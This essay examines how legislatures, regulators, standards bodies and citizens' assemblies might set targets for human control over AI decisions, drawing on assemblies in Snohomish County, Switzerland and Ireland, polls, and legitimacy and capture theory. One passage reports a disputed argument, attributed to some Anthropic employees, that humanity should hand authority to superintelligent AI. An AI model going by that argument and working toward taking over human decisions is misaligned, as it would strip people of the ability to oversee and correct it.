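In 2025 journalists revealed that city workers in Washington State had used ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy, as KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) recounts. The non-profit Civic Genius then organised a civic assembly (the usual American name for a citizens' assembly) in Snohomish County, with money from five foundations. The county is part of the Seattle area and has over 870,000 residents. Its council passed a resolution supporting the assembly and agreed to receive the recommendations, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*.

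Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. It then drew 40 members to reflect the county's mix of ages, genders, races and areas. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article sponsored by a company whose chief executive spoke to the assembly, reports that 32 people came on the first day and 29 took part in the final vote. This probably explains why New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* counts 40 members and KNKX counts 29. Members received $500 each for three weekends in May and June 2026.

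The question was "How should your local government use AI?" An earlier version, in the National Civic League's announcement *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, was about using AI "to make services more effective and efficient". Both versions assume that the county will use AI, which it was already doing. For example, software called Cora helps its emergency-call operators decide what to ask. Hillary Moralez, an assembly member who had hoped to stop all use of AI, told KNKX that she now understood this was "completely not an option".

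Facilitators also kept members to the question. Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* that when some members wanted more time on the environmental impact of data centres, the organisers said they had to stick to what the council needed guidance on. A few members wrote their own environmental proposals, which the organisers eventually added as an appendix.

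Members passed 35 of more than 50 recommendations, each of which needed 80% support in an anonymous vote. One was that the county ensure that humans always make final decisions. Another, which won over 95% of the vote, was that when an algorithm's output harms a resident, "a county employee shall manually verify the outcome and provide an avenue for appeal". Members also wanted a "human oversight board" of technical experts, residents and county staff, which would classify AI systems by risk and plan how to audit them.

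The rule on harmful results is close to a human-control target of 100%, much like California's rule on insurers' refusals. It specifies which decisions it covers and what a person must do, and an auditor could count the cases an employee had verified. In the invented benefits agency, it would apply to all 100,000 refusals. But the wording doesn't specify how thorough the check must be. If "manually verify" meant deciding each case afresh, at 30 minutes a case, the agency would need about thirty full-time staff instead of the six who re-decide 20%. If it meant spending three minutes confirming the software's answer, three would be enough.

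Members were less willing to protect the jobs of the people who make the decisions. A proposal that the county should use AI "as a tool for employees", not to replace "an entire department or position class", won 79% of the vote and needed 80% to pass. If all 29 members voted, it fell one vote short. Jessica Rhodes, a member who described herself as "very against AI", explained that the group couldn't justify making employers keep every employee while also paying for a system that did their work. The proposal still reached the council, because the final report included proposals that won between 50% and 80% of the vote as having "broad support".

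Together, these results leave a gap, because a county could follow the rule on final decisions by having a handful of employees approve the output of software that had replaced the rest of their department. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence because governments need their work, and a rule about who makes the final decision does little to preserve that influence.

One group in the assembly also proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit found to have an error rate above 15%, while others thought 5% more appropriate. KNKX does not report whether either figure reached the final vote. Both figures limit the software's mistakes rather than set a level of human influence, but such a limit could determine what happens when a system fails. The discussion shows that ordinary residents can debate a threshold sensibly once somebody proposes one.

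Members were due to present their report to the council on 8 July. Soon afterwards, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported that the council had recognised their work. Any new rules would still go through the county's normal process of public meetings, comment and hearings, which HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* described as a final check. Council member Jared Mead told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything but he hoped to pass as many recommendations as possible. As of early December 2026, the council is not known to have turned any of them into law.

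### French-speaking Switzerland: a principle without a proposal

In Switzerland a university, not a government, convened the assembly. The AI Center at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva and paid for it with help from a foundation. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, 734 people answered a survey, and 177 of them volunteered for four days of meetings in November 2025. The organisers drew 40 members in a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and political position.

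The weighting corrected only part of the bias among volunteers. About 49% of volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44% of all survey respondents, and the draw reduced that share to 37.5%. People at the right-hand end of the political scale made up 11.2% of respondents but only 6.8% of volunteers, and the draw raised their share only to 8.1%.

With no single question to answer, members identified eight groups of issues, reduced them to five, and wrote proposals on each for society and for policymakers. Their strongest statement on human control is in the preamble, which says that participants "do not support AI making decisions in their place" and want "a relationship of control rather than dependence". It also calls for limits on AI systems' capacity to decide autonomously, and for everyone to be free not to use AI.

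The organisers compiled the preamble from members' spontaneous remarks at the end of the assembly, and none of the formal proposals puts this principle into effect. Members asked for a federal AI office, a label for human-made work, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit good practice. But they didn't list any decisions that AI may not make alone. The EPFL AI Center's web summary, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, describes the proposals as centred on privacy, transparency and "meaningful human control", which overstates how much they deal with human control.

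The preamble doesn't seem to come from hostility to AI. In an exit survey, 39 members reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than they had held before. The centre's co-director, Marcel Salathé, was also one of the main expert speakers, which could have contributed to the change. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but a speaker can influence people without seeming biased.

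The survey held before the assembly is also relevant to who should set a target. When asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI, 31% of respondents chose the Swiss government, 17% chose independent bodies such as NGOs and expert committees, and 6% chose technology companies. Another 27% didn't know. Only about a tenth of the people invited took part, and they answered before any deliberation, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

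No public authority had commissioned the assembly, so none was obliged to reply to its members. The centre plans to publicise the proposals and look for ways to bring them into later debates. In the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, Salathé suggests extending the exercise to all of Switzerland's language regions.

### Health care in Ireland and work in California

In 2024 the patient group IPPOSI (the Irish Platform for Patient Organisations, Science and Industry) convened a jury of 24 people to recommend how Ireland should use AI in health care. RTÉ reported that any adult living in Ireland could apply, so recruitment began with volunteers instead of random invitations, although the organisers wanted the final group to represent the population. The jurors questioned expert witnesses online from September and met in person at the end of November. Saintraint (2025), in *IPPOSI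 Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*, puts the whole process at 12 weeks.

The jurors made 25 recommendations. They centred on a belief that AI in health care "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them", as The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reported. This red line rules out a hospital with no doctors but allows very different amounts of human control. A radiologist works alongside AI whether they study every scan before seeing the software's answer or sign 200 of its reports a day.

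The jury wanted a new statutory regulator to deal with the details. The regulator would write and enforce standards, license AI systems, publish compliance reports and impose penalties. A separate commissioner would handle complaints from the public. The jurors therefore chose a principle themselves and left an expert body to work out what it requires. In practice, the regulator would largely decide how much doctors must do.

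The government hadn't commissioned the jury, so the jurors sent their findings to the ministers for health and enterprise in an open letter. Richard Greene, the health service's chief clinical information officer, welcomed the emphasis on people and said that AI should be an aid to professionals, "not a replacement". He had served on the panel that oversaw the jury, which makes his support weaker evidence of the government's view.

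California's state government ran its own exercise through its Engaged California programme, which invited the public to explain how AI could affect the job market and their own work. According to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), people could respond between 7 May and 2 July, and small-group discussions followed. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* explains that a lottery would choose the participants from interested respondents. Since the lottery drew only on volunteers, it could not make the groups representative of California.

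Over 2,700 people contributed through the surveys and discussions, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. Engaged California asked how AI might affect work, which is useful for learning what workers fear and hope for. It didn't ask which tasks, or what share of tasks, people should keep, so the exercise was unlikely to produce a target level of human control. The state planned to send a final report to its policy leaders in autumn 2026, and it is too early to judge what they will do with it.

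### What AI companies asked, and what followed

Before 2025, when their products were mostly chatbots, AI companies consulted the public on a larger scale. Meta started in 2022 with an exercise on bullying in virtual reality that involved nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. It then held forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024 with James Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford. The first of these forums had 1,545 participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, and *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) reports its results.

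Meta's first forum on generative AI had two online sessions. Democracy Technologies reports that one covered the question "What principles should guide how AI chatbots offer guidance and advice?" and the other covered principles for how chatbots interact with people. According to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, the recurring theme in Meta's forums was that people accept many uses of chatbots if companies inform them properly. A company could meet this disclosure condition without giving people any control over what its chatbot does.

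In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave grants to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, and mainly produced methods for consulting the public. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised the programme, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people on how its models should behave and made some changes to its published rules for the models, but the survey involved no deliberation.

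Anthropic's experiment had the most direct effect on a model. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to collect principles from about 1,000 Americans. Participants proposed statements online and voted on other people's, which is quicker than holding an assembly but gives people little chance to hear each other's reasons. Anthropic then trained a model on the principles with broad support. According to Landemore, its answers were less biased in some areas than those of a model trained on principles written by Anthropic's staff.

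The public helped write the principles for an experimental Anthropic model, but the company didn't use the same process for Claude, its main product. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, including towards human oversight. Landemore objects that a small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and a few outside experts but not from the public. She makes a similar complaint about Meta, whose forums she describes as one-off pilots that measured sentiment.

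### How much will people delegate to agents?

Human control becomes a more practical question with AI agents that can book a trip or make a payment. In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents with 503 people in India and the United States. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as the other companies involved. The lab's announcement of the results, *People Shaping AI*, calls the forum the first to span the industry.

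The forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. The answers can show which tasks people would hand over, but they are less useful for deciding how often an agent should stop and ask, which is closer to a question about the level of control. The Collective Intelligence Project, which advised the forum, addressed that level more directly in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, where it asked what "leeway and limits" agents should have and how to trade oversight against convenience and speed.

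The companies had not committed in advance to adopting a level chosen by the participants. An earlier announcement, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, describes the purpose as gathering public feedback. The companies chose to pay for a forum with that purpose, and companies can use feedback to design a better product without giving the public any authority over it.

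A forum of this size could still measure support for a given level of human control fairly well. With 503 randomly chosen people, the margin of sampling error is about 4 percentage points, or about 6 for each country if half came from each. If the organisers asked participants to choose between human approval of every payment, only payments over $100, or none, they could learn how views differed between the two countries and how discussion changed them.

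### Why so few numbers?

The three bodies that wrote their own recommendations dealt with the four parts of a human-control target very unevenly:

| Part of a target | Snohomish County | French-speaking Switzerland | IPPOSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Final decisions and results that harm a resident | Decisions AI would make in people's place | Health care |
| Measure | Whether an employee verified the result | None | None |
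| Level | All such decisions and results | Less autonomy for AI | AI never replaces people |
| Breach and review | Appeals, audits and an oversight board | An independent audit body | A regulator with power to penalise |

These results mostly support the idea that citizens produce principles and red lines but seldom measurable levels. But "always" and "never" can be levels too, and Snohomish's rule on harmful results is specific enough for an auditor to test. None of the three bodies is known to have recommended a level between those two. State legislators left the same gap when they wrote rules for health insurers, so the gap isn't unique to people without political experience.

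The question members were asked is probably the main cause. Meta asked for principles, so it was likely to get them. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* reports on an Australian jury of 30 people that considered "Under which circumstances, if any" the country's health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. That wording invites a list of conditions. Even Landemore, who wants a much larger consultation, would ask people what AI should "never be allowed to do", which invites red lines. In contrast, the Irish assembly on abortion had numbers on its ballot.

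A shortage of time is a less convincing explanation, because a group in Snohomish arrived at its 15% error limit by the second weekend. But time does affect how carefully members can weigh a number. The Snohomish members had about 40 hours to learn about AI and work through more than 50 proposals, which left less than 48 minutes for each. The Swiss members drafted and approved all their proposals on the last of their four days. To compare the costs of several levels of human review, either group would have had to drop other subjects.

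The high voting threshold is another likely cause, since any six of the 29 voters in Snohomish could block a proposal. Members who disagree about a limit can still agree to measure errors, and over 95% voted for audits of each system's accuracy and reliability. The recommendation, as Barrett and Greene quote it, has no pass mark.

Members may also sincerely want all or nothing. Someone who thinks every refused claimant deserves a human decision would find a 20% target unfair to the other 80%, and would vote for 100% however the organisers put the question. The Snohomish vote on harmful results fits this view. But the same members voted almost unanimously for the county to consider the budget implications, so some might have accepted less than 100% if they had seen how many staff 100% would require.

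An organiser could test these explanations by asking half the participants the usual open question and giving the other half a list of shares from 0% to 100%, with the expected staff and errors for each. If the second group still voted overwhelmingly for 100%, the absolute language would probably reflect what people believe. If its votes were spread along the scale, people would be more willing to compromise than their answers to the usual question suggest.

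A deliberative poll would suit this test better than an assembly, because no option needs 80% support. In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used one to examine the proposals in Colorado's AI Act. It asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss them, and compared their answers with those of control groups (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). Colorado has since replaced the act, but the same design could test a human-control target before it became law.

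## Which route gives a target legitimacy?

Suppose a deliberative poll or an assembly settled on a target, such as requiring officials to re-decide 20% of refusals. Claimants who wanted 100% and taxpayers who wanted none would both have to live with it. Whether they ought to accept it is a moral question about who set the target and how, which is separate from the empirical question of whether they do. An agency could win support for a low target by publishing misleading error rates, and a fair process could produce a target that most people resent.

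A legislature has the best moral claim to set a target for how much power people keep over government or society, mainly because nearly every adult citizen can help vote out the people who set it. The evidence on whether people accept such decisions favours a legislature less. Americans trust elected officials with AI less than they trust independent experts, and in an experiment, people whose side lost a parliamentary vote thought it fairer if somebody outside parliament had advised on it first. For a narrow safety target, such as the share of dosing decisions that pharmacists check, an expert body's claim may be good enough.

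### Input, throughput and output on each route

In his work on the European Union, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens having a say, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from good procedure, in 2013. She argued that good results can partly make up for citizens having little say, and that a strong say can partly make up for poor results. In her view, good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either, though bad procedure can discredit both.

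Legislatures have the strongest input legitimacy, which comes from people having a say in the decision, even though hardly anyone votes on AI alone. A regulator's input legitimacy comes from the law that created it, so it weakens as the law leaves more for the regulator to decide. When Congress orders the EPA to protect health with "an adequate margin of safety", voters have had some say in the resulting limit, but not much. Standards bodies are weakest, since the people with the time and money to attend mostly work for large companies. A citizens' assembly is unusual because it gives about 100 ordinary people a great deal of say and everyone else none.

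A well-run assembly probably does best on throughput legitimacy. Members hear opposing experts, and in Ireland the organisers published every vote count. Regulators usually have to give reasons that a court can check. Legislators debate in public, but they also make private deals, which is how Ireland's abortion law came to include a three-day wait that no assembly member had voted on. Standards committees answer every comment, but mostly out of public view.

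Expert bodies should earn the most legitimacy from their results when people agree on what a good result is. People mostly agree on this for drug doses, but not for human control. One claimant would call fewer wrong refusals a good result, while another would consider the system a failure if no person had looked at the file. Experts can't earn much legitimacy by delivering good results when the people affected disagree about what those are.

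### Do experts know how much control is enough?

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl thought that Americans had in effect left nuclear strategy to "guardians", a small elite that governs on everyone's behalf because it is supposed to know best. He argued that to deserve this role, guardians would need technical knowledge, moral knowledge of the public good, and enough virtue to pursue it. Specialists can offer the technical knowledge, at least in their own fields, but their training doesn't give them the moral knowledge or the virtue.

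The gap shows up in judgements about risk that look technical. Two AI systems might do the same job, one causing 100 serious errors every year and the other having a 1% chance each year of causing 10,000 and otherwise causing none. Experts could work out that the expected number of errors per year is 100 for both, but they have no special knowledge of whether a society should prefer the steady harm or the small chance of a disaster.

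In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko rejects Dahl's case, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. That is hard to deny, but somebody has to pick the people who judge best, and in a dispute over human control each side will nominate its own. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from "she knows better" to "she may decide" the expert/boss fallacy.

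A better reply from defenders of delegation is that lay judgement without expertise can defeat its own aims. Suppose voters want to protect claimants at the invented benefits agency and demand that officials check all 100,000 refusals, but don't pay for more staff. The six officials have 10,000 hours a year, or six minutes per case. When they spent 30 minutes on each case, they reviewed 20,000 and corrected 800 wrong refusals. If a six-minute check catches only one wrong refusal in ten, they will now correct 500, leaving 300 more people wrongly refused than before.

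This is a strong reason to consult experts before choosing a level, but it doesn't establish that experts should choose. Voters who had heard the figures might still want a person to see every file, or might decide to pay for thirty officials. A harder version of the objection is that people can't tell which experts to believe. Even then, voters who choose the wrong level themselves can't blame anyone else, so they have more reason to learn from the mistake than if experts had made it for them.

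LSE's *Democracy or Decision-Making by Experts?* raises a problem for defenders of democracy who argue that popular decisions are more likely to be correct. Anyone who can know the right decision independently of the vote could simply make it, and the vote would be redundant. The case for letting people set a target for their own influence should rest on the influence being theirs, not on their being good at setting it. If an expert body fixed how much say people keep in government, it would take away an important part of that say, however high it set the target. Tucker's rule against delegating big choices about values or political power leads to the same conclusion.

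Dahl's argument is much weaker against a regulator that decides how many prescriptions a doctor should check, because patients lose little self-government and most of them want the same thing.

### Does an assembly ask everyone else to defer blindly?

Dahl later proposed a remedy close to a citizens' assembly in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand randomly chosen citizens who would study an issue for about a year. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) against giving such a body the power to decide. Only its members have studied the evidence and heard each other's reasons. Lafont calls it blind deference to expect a citizen who disagrees with them to obey anyway, when she didn't choose them, can't remove them and has no assurance that they share her values.

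Lafont anticipates the reply that randomly selected members mirror the population. They do at the start, but deliberation is supposed to change their minds, and the better it works, the less their views resemble those of the rest of the public. Experiments with deliberative polls support her premise, since participants in *America in One Room* moved away from views that the control group kept. Lafont would still use assemblies to challenge laws and inform public debate, so that other citizens can decide whether they are persuaded.

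Hélène Landemore, the political theorist who advised OpenAI's consultation programme, argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that selection by lot gives everyone an equal chance to rule, whereas elections favour people who are rich, confident or well connected. Voters also defer to legislators on most questions without following the debate, so blind deference is not unique to assemblies. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, who would replace elected legislatures with assemblies on single subjects, adds that voters know too little about what their representatives do to hold them to account.

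Everyone has an equal chance of serving in a citizens' assembly, but that chance is tiny. Ireland had about 3.4 million registered voters in 2018, so each had roughly a 1 in 34,000 chance of a seat in an assembly of 99. With a new assembly every year, someone eligible for 60 years would have about a 1 in 570 chance of ever serving. Landemore wants many more assemblies, which would raise that chance, but most people would still have no part in setting any particular target.

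Both arguments are stronger when the target concerns self-government. If the aim is to keep influence with people generally, it is awkward to set the target in a way that gives more than 99.99% of them no part in it. But an elected legislature spreads influence less evenly than its defenders admit, and an assembly at least includes people who would never win an election. Lafont's objection seems decisive against letting an assembly impose a society-wide level, but it has little force against letting an assembly propose one to legislators or to voters, who made the final decision in Ireland.

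### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, senior figures at some of the largest AI companies argued publicly about whether people should give up some decisions altogether. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to Mills, they reason that refusing becomes irrational once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

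Anthropic disputes Axios's account. A spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". In a follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he distinguishes handing governance to AI, which he opposes, from automating particular tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks is often desirable. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post didn't address his earlier remarks.

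Meta's Alexandr Wang had written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Anthropic's Dario Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. None of the three is neutral. Amodei and Altman run companies that sell AI, Wang leads Meta's work on it, and Anthropic had listed its shares the week before.

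On paper they agree that AI shouldn't govern people, but they don't say where doing a task ends and governing begins. Driving a car is clearly a task. Refusing a benefit claim is a task to the company that sells the software, but to the claimant it is a decision by the state. Whoever draws the line decides which decisions a human-control target covers, so a company that drew it would also be deciding the size of its own market. Amodei's phrase about democratic processes rules out leaving the line to companies alone, but it doesn't specify whether a legislature, an assembly or a regulator that answers to one of them should draw it.

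In the argument attributed to Anthropic's employees, better results are reason enough to hand over a decision, so the argument rests entirely on output legitimacy. Many people disagree. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran an online exercise with 1,103 people in 69 countries and asked them to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. But 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Two-thirds of the participants were under 35 and all had internet access, so they don't represent the world's population.

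A majority could probably vote legitimately to hand a single task, such as reading X-rays, to AI, because a later majority could take the task back. A vote to let AI write the laws would be different if later voters could not reverse it. Those voters would be living under a decision they had no say in and could not undo, however large the original majority was.

### Do people accept decisions that go against them?

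People who get the outcome they want tend to call the process fair, regardless of how it was run. In 2019, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues concluded from a large set of experiments that people's acceptance of a decision depends far more on whether they like the outcome than on the procedure. The useful test of a route is therefore how people react when they dislike the target it sets.

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, gave this test to 1,309 Irish adults. Participants first stated whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week. Each then read an invented account of how the country had decided the matter, and the decision always went against the participant. In some versions an assembly had advised on it, and parliament or a referendum then followed or overruled the advice. Participants rated the fairness of the process, and their own willingness to accept the decision,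 from 0 to 10. The study's regression results imply these average scores, with fairness first and acceptance second:

| Who made the final decision | No assembly | Assembly's advice followed | Assembly's advice overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 4.7 / 5.5 | 5.9 / 6.3 | 5.0 / 5.6 |
| Referendum | 6.3 / 6.8 | 6.9 / 7.1 | 6.9 / 7.0 |

On average, an assembly raised fairness by 0.7 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and acceptance by 0.4. A referendum raised fairness by 1.5 points and acceptance by 1.1. When the final decision overruled the assembly, the assembly had no detectable effect on acceptance, positive or negative. People with little trust in politicians accounted for most of the assembly's effect.

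The benefit of following an assembly's advice is hard to interpret because every participant was on the losing side. The advice was therefore followed only when the assembly had also opposed the participant's view. Participants accepted the outcome more readily when two bodies had disagreed with them than when one had taken their side. They may have admired the procedure or concluded that most well-informed people held the other view.

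Another possible explanation is that people see assembly members as more "like themselves" than politicians are. Germann and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Pow, van Dijk and Marien, *It's Not Just the Taking Part That Counts*, as evidence for this. The similarity could make a loss easier to accept from an assembly, but seeing someone as similar does not mean agreeing to be ruled by them. Support for choosing decision-makers by lot is mixed in both Belgium and Northern Ireland.

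A larger experiment was less favourable to assemblies. Graham (2026), in *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?*, compared them with five other sources of advice across 42 policy issues, using 2,376 participants. Assemblies made a decision seem more legitimate than no outside advice did, but experts and written consultations helped more. Opinion polls were the only source that reduced perceived legitimacy. Advice made parliamentary decisions seem more legitimate but had no such effect on referendums. The increase was largest among people on the losing side, but it did not make them more willing to accept the outcome.

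The two studies agree that a referendum starts with an advantage in legitimacy and that outside advice makes parliament's decisions more legitimate. They differ on whether advice makes the losing side accept a result. Graham's study deserves more weight on that point because it covered a wider range of issues, while the Irish study used one policy in a country where most voters had heard of assemblies. Experts did not take the final decision in either study, so the results give more support to a legislature that consults experts than to a regulator acting alone.

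*AI and Collective Decisions* tested a way to increase "losers' consent", the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 181 Americans to vote on proposals such as a $30 minimum wage, then told all of them that the decision had gone the other way. About half also explored a display of other participants' likely positions, with recordings of people describing their own experience. This group trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and understood it better, by 0.77. They were also more willing to comply, by 0.34, though the statistical support for this was weaker. Their opinions on the policies barely changed.

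An AI system had also interviewed some participants for 45 minutes beforehand. These participants felt more heard, but the display raised their trust by only about 0.18. They may have been more resentful about losing because they had explained themselves at length. One interviewee in the study took a favorable result as evidence of being heard: "When it went my way... they must have listened."

To keep the experiment consistent, the researchers chose which profiles the display showed each person so that average support matched the predetermined result. This is reasonable in a laboratory, but it means that trust rose in response to a misleading account of what others thought. An agency could select profiles in the same way to make a low level of human review look popular.

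None of these participants was deciding about human control of AI, and none had a real benefit or job at stake. An experimenter could adapt the Irish design fairly easily by telling people that officials will re-decide either 5% or 50% of refusals and varying who chose the figure.

### Whom do people want to decide?

Pollsters have asked more directly who should make rules for AI, but not who should set a target for human control. Four American polls from 2026 give a fair idea of the range: Fathom's *AI Governance*, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*.

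| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fathom | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | Independent experts 71%, technology companies 61%, federal agencies 51%, elected officials 37% |
| Navigator Research | Which three do you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organisation 21%, none of those listed 17% |
| Verasight | Who should have the final say when government and AI companies disagree over safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
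| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Should federal or state government take the lead? | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |

Poll answers depend heavily on the options offered. Technology companies do well when people can approve of several bodies, but badly when people have to choose between companies and government. When a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll asked voters about a bipartisan government agency, 74% wanted one (MediaPost, *Poll*, 2026). A poll for a group founded by Alex Bores, a politician who campaigns on AI safety, found that voters in both parties wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026). The wording favoured that answer, since few people would side with billionaires over the public.

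The preference for independent experts is more robust, since they came first in two polls with different formats. Fathom, which wants outside experts to have a larger role, reads this as a mandate for them. It does count against assuming that a legislature's vote will settle the matter. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in a September poll of 2,140 adults, eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, while 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

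But people who trust experts to regulate AI may be thinking of dangerous products, where expertise matters most. They haven't necessarily agreed to let experts decide how much power the public keeps. In a British survey about AI in public services, more than half of respondents wanted the public consulted before officials introduced it, and only one in five would leave the decision to experts, according to Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025). Legislators could satisfy most of both groups by publishing independent advice, consulting the public and then voting on the target level themselves.

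### What about people in other countries?

Every route described so far is accountable mainly to people inside one country or region. This matters little for the benefits agency, whose decisions mostly affect residents. An assembly chosen from postal addresses can even include residents who can't vote in national elections because they aren't citizens. The limit is much more serious if American legislators decide how closely people must supervise AI systems that help build more powerful ones, because a failure could harm people in Kenya or Brazil, who had no vote.

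*The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that no state can govern nuclear weapons democratically by itself, because their use would affect people all over the world. Applied strictly, the same reasoning would make most national climate and defence policy undemocratic, yet few people would conclude that parliaments should stop making it. A more workable version is that the larger the effects abroad, the less a purely domestic vote can justify, and the more a country owes outsiders a hearing and reasons for its decision.

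European standards bodies have an unexpected claim to legitimacy because they give countries outside the EU a vote. The national standards bodies of Britain, Norway and Switzerland vote on the draft standards that EU law will rely on, but ordinary residents of those countries have hardly any influence over those votes.

On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Landemore (2026) discussed why elected officials, experts and companies shouldn't settle AI's purpose by themselves, and set out a plan for consulting the public globally. A small precedent is the Global Assembly of 2021, in which about 100 people chosen by lot from around the world discussed the climate crisis. Size is a difficulty, because in a random group of 1,000 people worldwide, a country of 10 million would have about one member, and India and China together would have about 350.

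A global assembly would also need the countries with the most advanced AI to follow its recommendations. In Fathom's poll, 49% of Americans preferred international coordination on the most advanced AI, while 41% wanted the United States to keep full control. But Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when the question mentioned ceding American control. A global assembly could still recommend a minimum level of human control that national legislatures might adopt one by one. Each legislature would keep its own vote, and people in other countries would have had at least some part in choosing that minimum.

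## Which route is hardest for industry to capture?

A citizens' assembly is the hardest for industry to fill with its own people, because organisers draw the members by lot. But companies can influence the question the members receive, the experts they hear and what politicians do with their advice. Standards bodies are the most exposed, since company employees help to write the text. Regulators and legislatures fall in between. AI companies spend heavily to influence them, though US law makes much of that spending public and voters can punish it.

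Nearly all the evidence concerns AI rules in general, because hardly any targets for human control exist yet. The evidence on who takes part and who pays is also much stronger than the evidence on whether anyone has distorted a rule.

### What counts as capture?

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and that it works mainly for their benefit. A few firms with a lot at stake can easily organise to influence a rule, while the many people it harms each lose too little to fight it. In the invented benefits agency, halving the review target to 10% would leave 400 more people wrongly refused each year. The software company would know how much the change was worth to it, while most of those people would never learn that an official could have caught the mistake.

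Stigler also explained why firms and professions sometimes ask for strict rules. Occupational licensing, one of his examples, lets a profession keep out competitors. Similarly, a large AI company might welcome an expensive audit that smaller rivals can't afford. Professionals can also gain from rules on human control. The California Medical Association sponsored the law that lets only clinicians make insurers' refusals, which protects patients but also doctors' authority and work. Pressure from software companies could therefore make a target too low, while pressure from people whose jobs depend on it could make it too high.

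Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought that scholars were too quick to see capture wherever a rule suited an industry. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), they proposed a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. set out what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

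Suppose legislators require officials to re-decide 20% of refusals before seeing the software's answer, and a regulator later lets them see the answer first. Officials then correct 200 of the 1,000 wrong refusals they review each year, instead of 800. The harm to claimants would be clear, but to call this capture, Carpenter and Moss would also want evidence that the software company had pushed for the change, such as its letters to the regulator. If the regulator had only asked the company for its error logs and then decided for itself, it would have relied on industry knowledge without being captured.

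In the same book, James Kwak described a subtler problem he called cultural capture. Officials may come to see a question as the industry does because they share its background or spend their days with its staff. Nobody has to intend this, so a test for intent can miss it.

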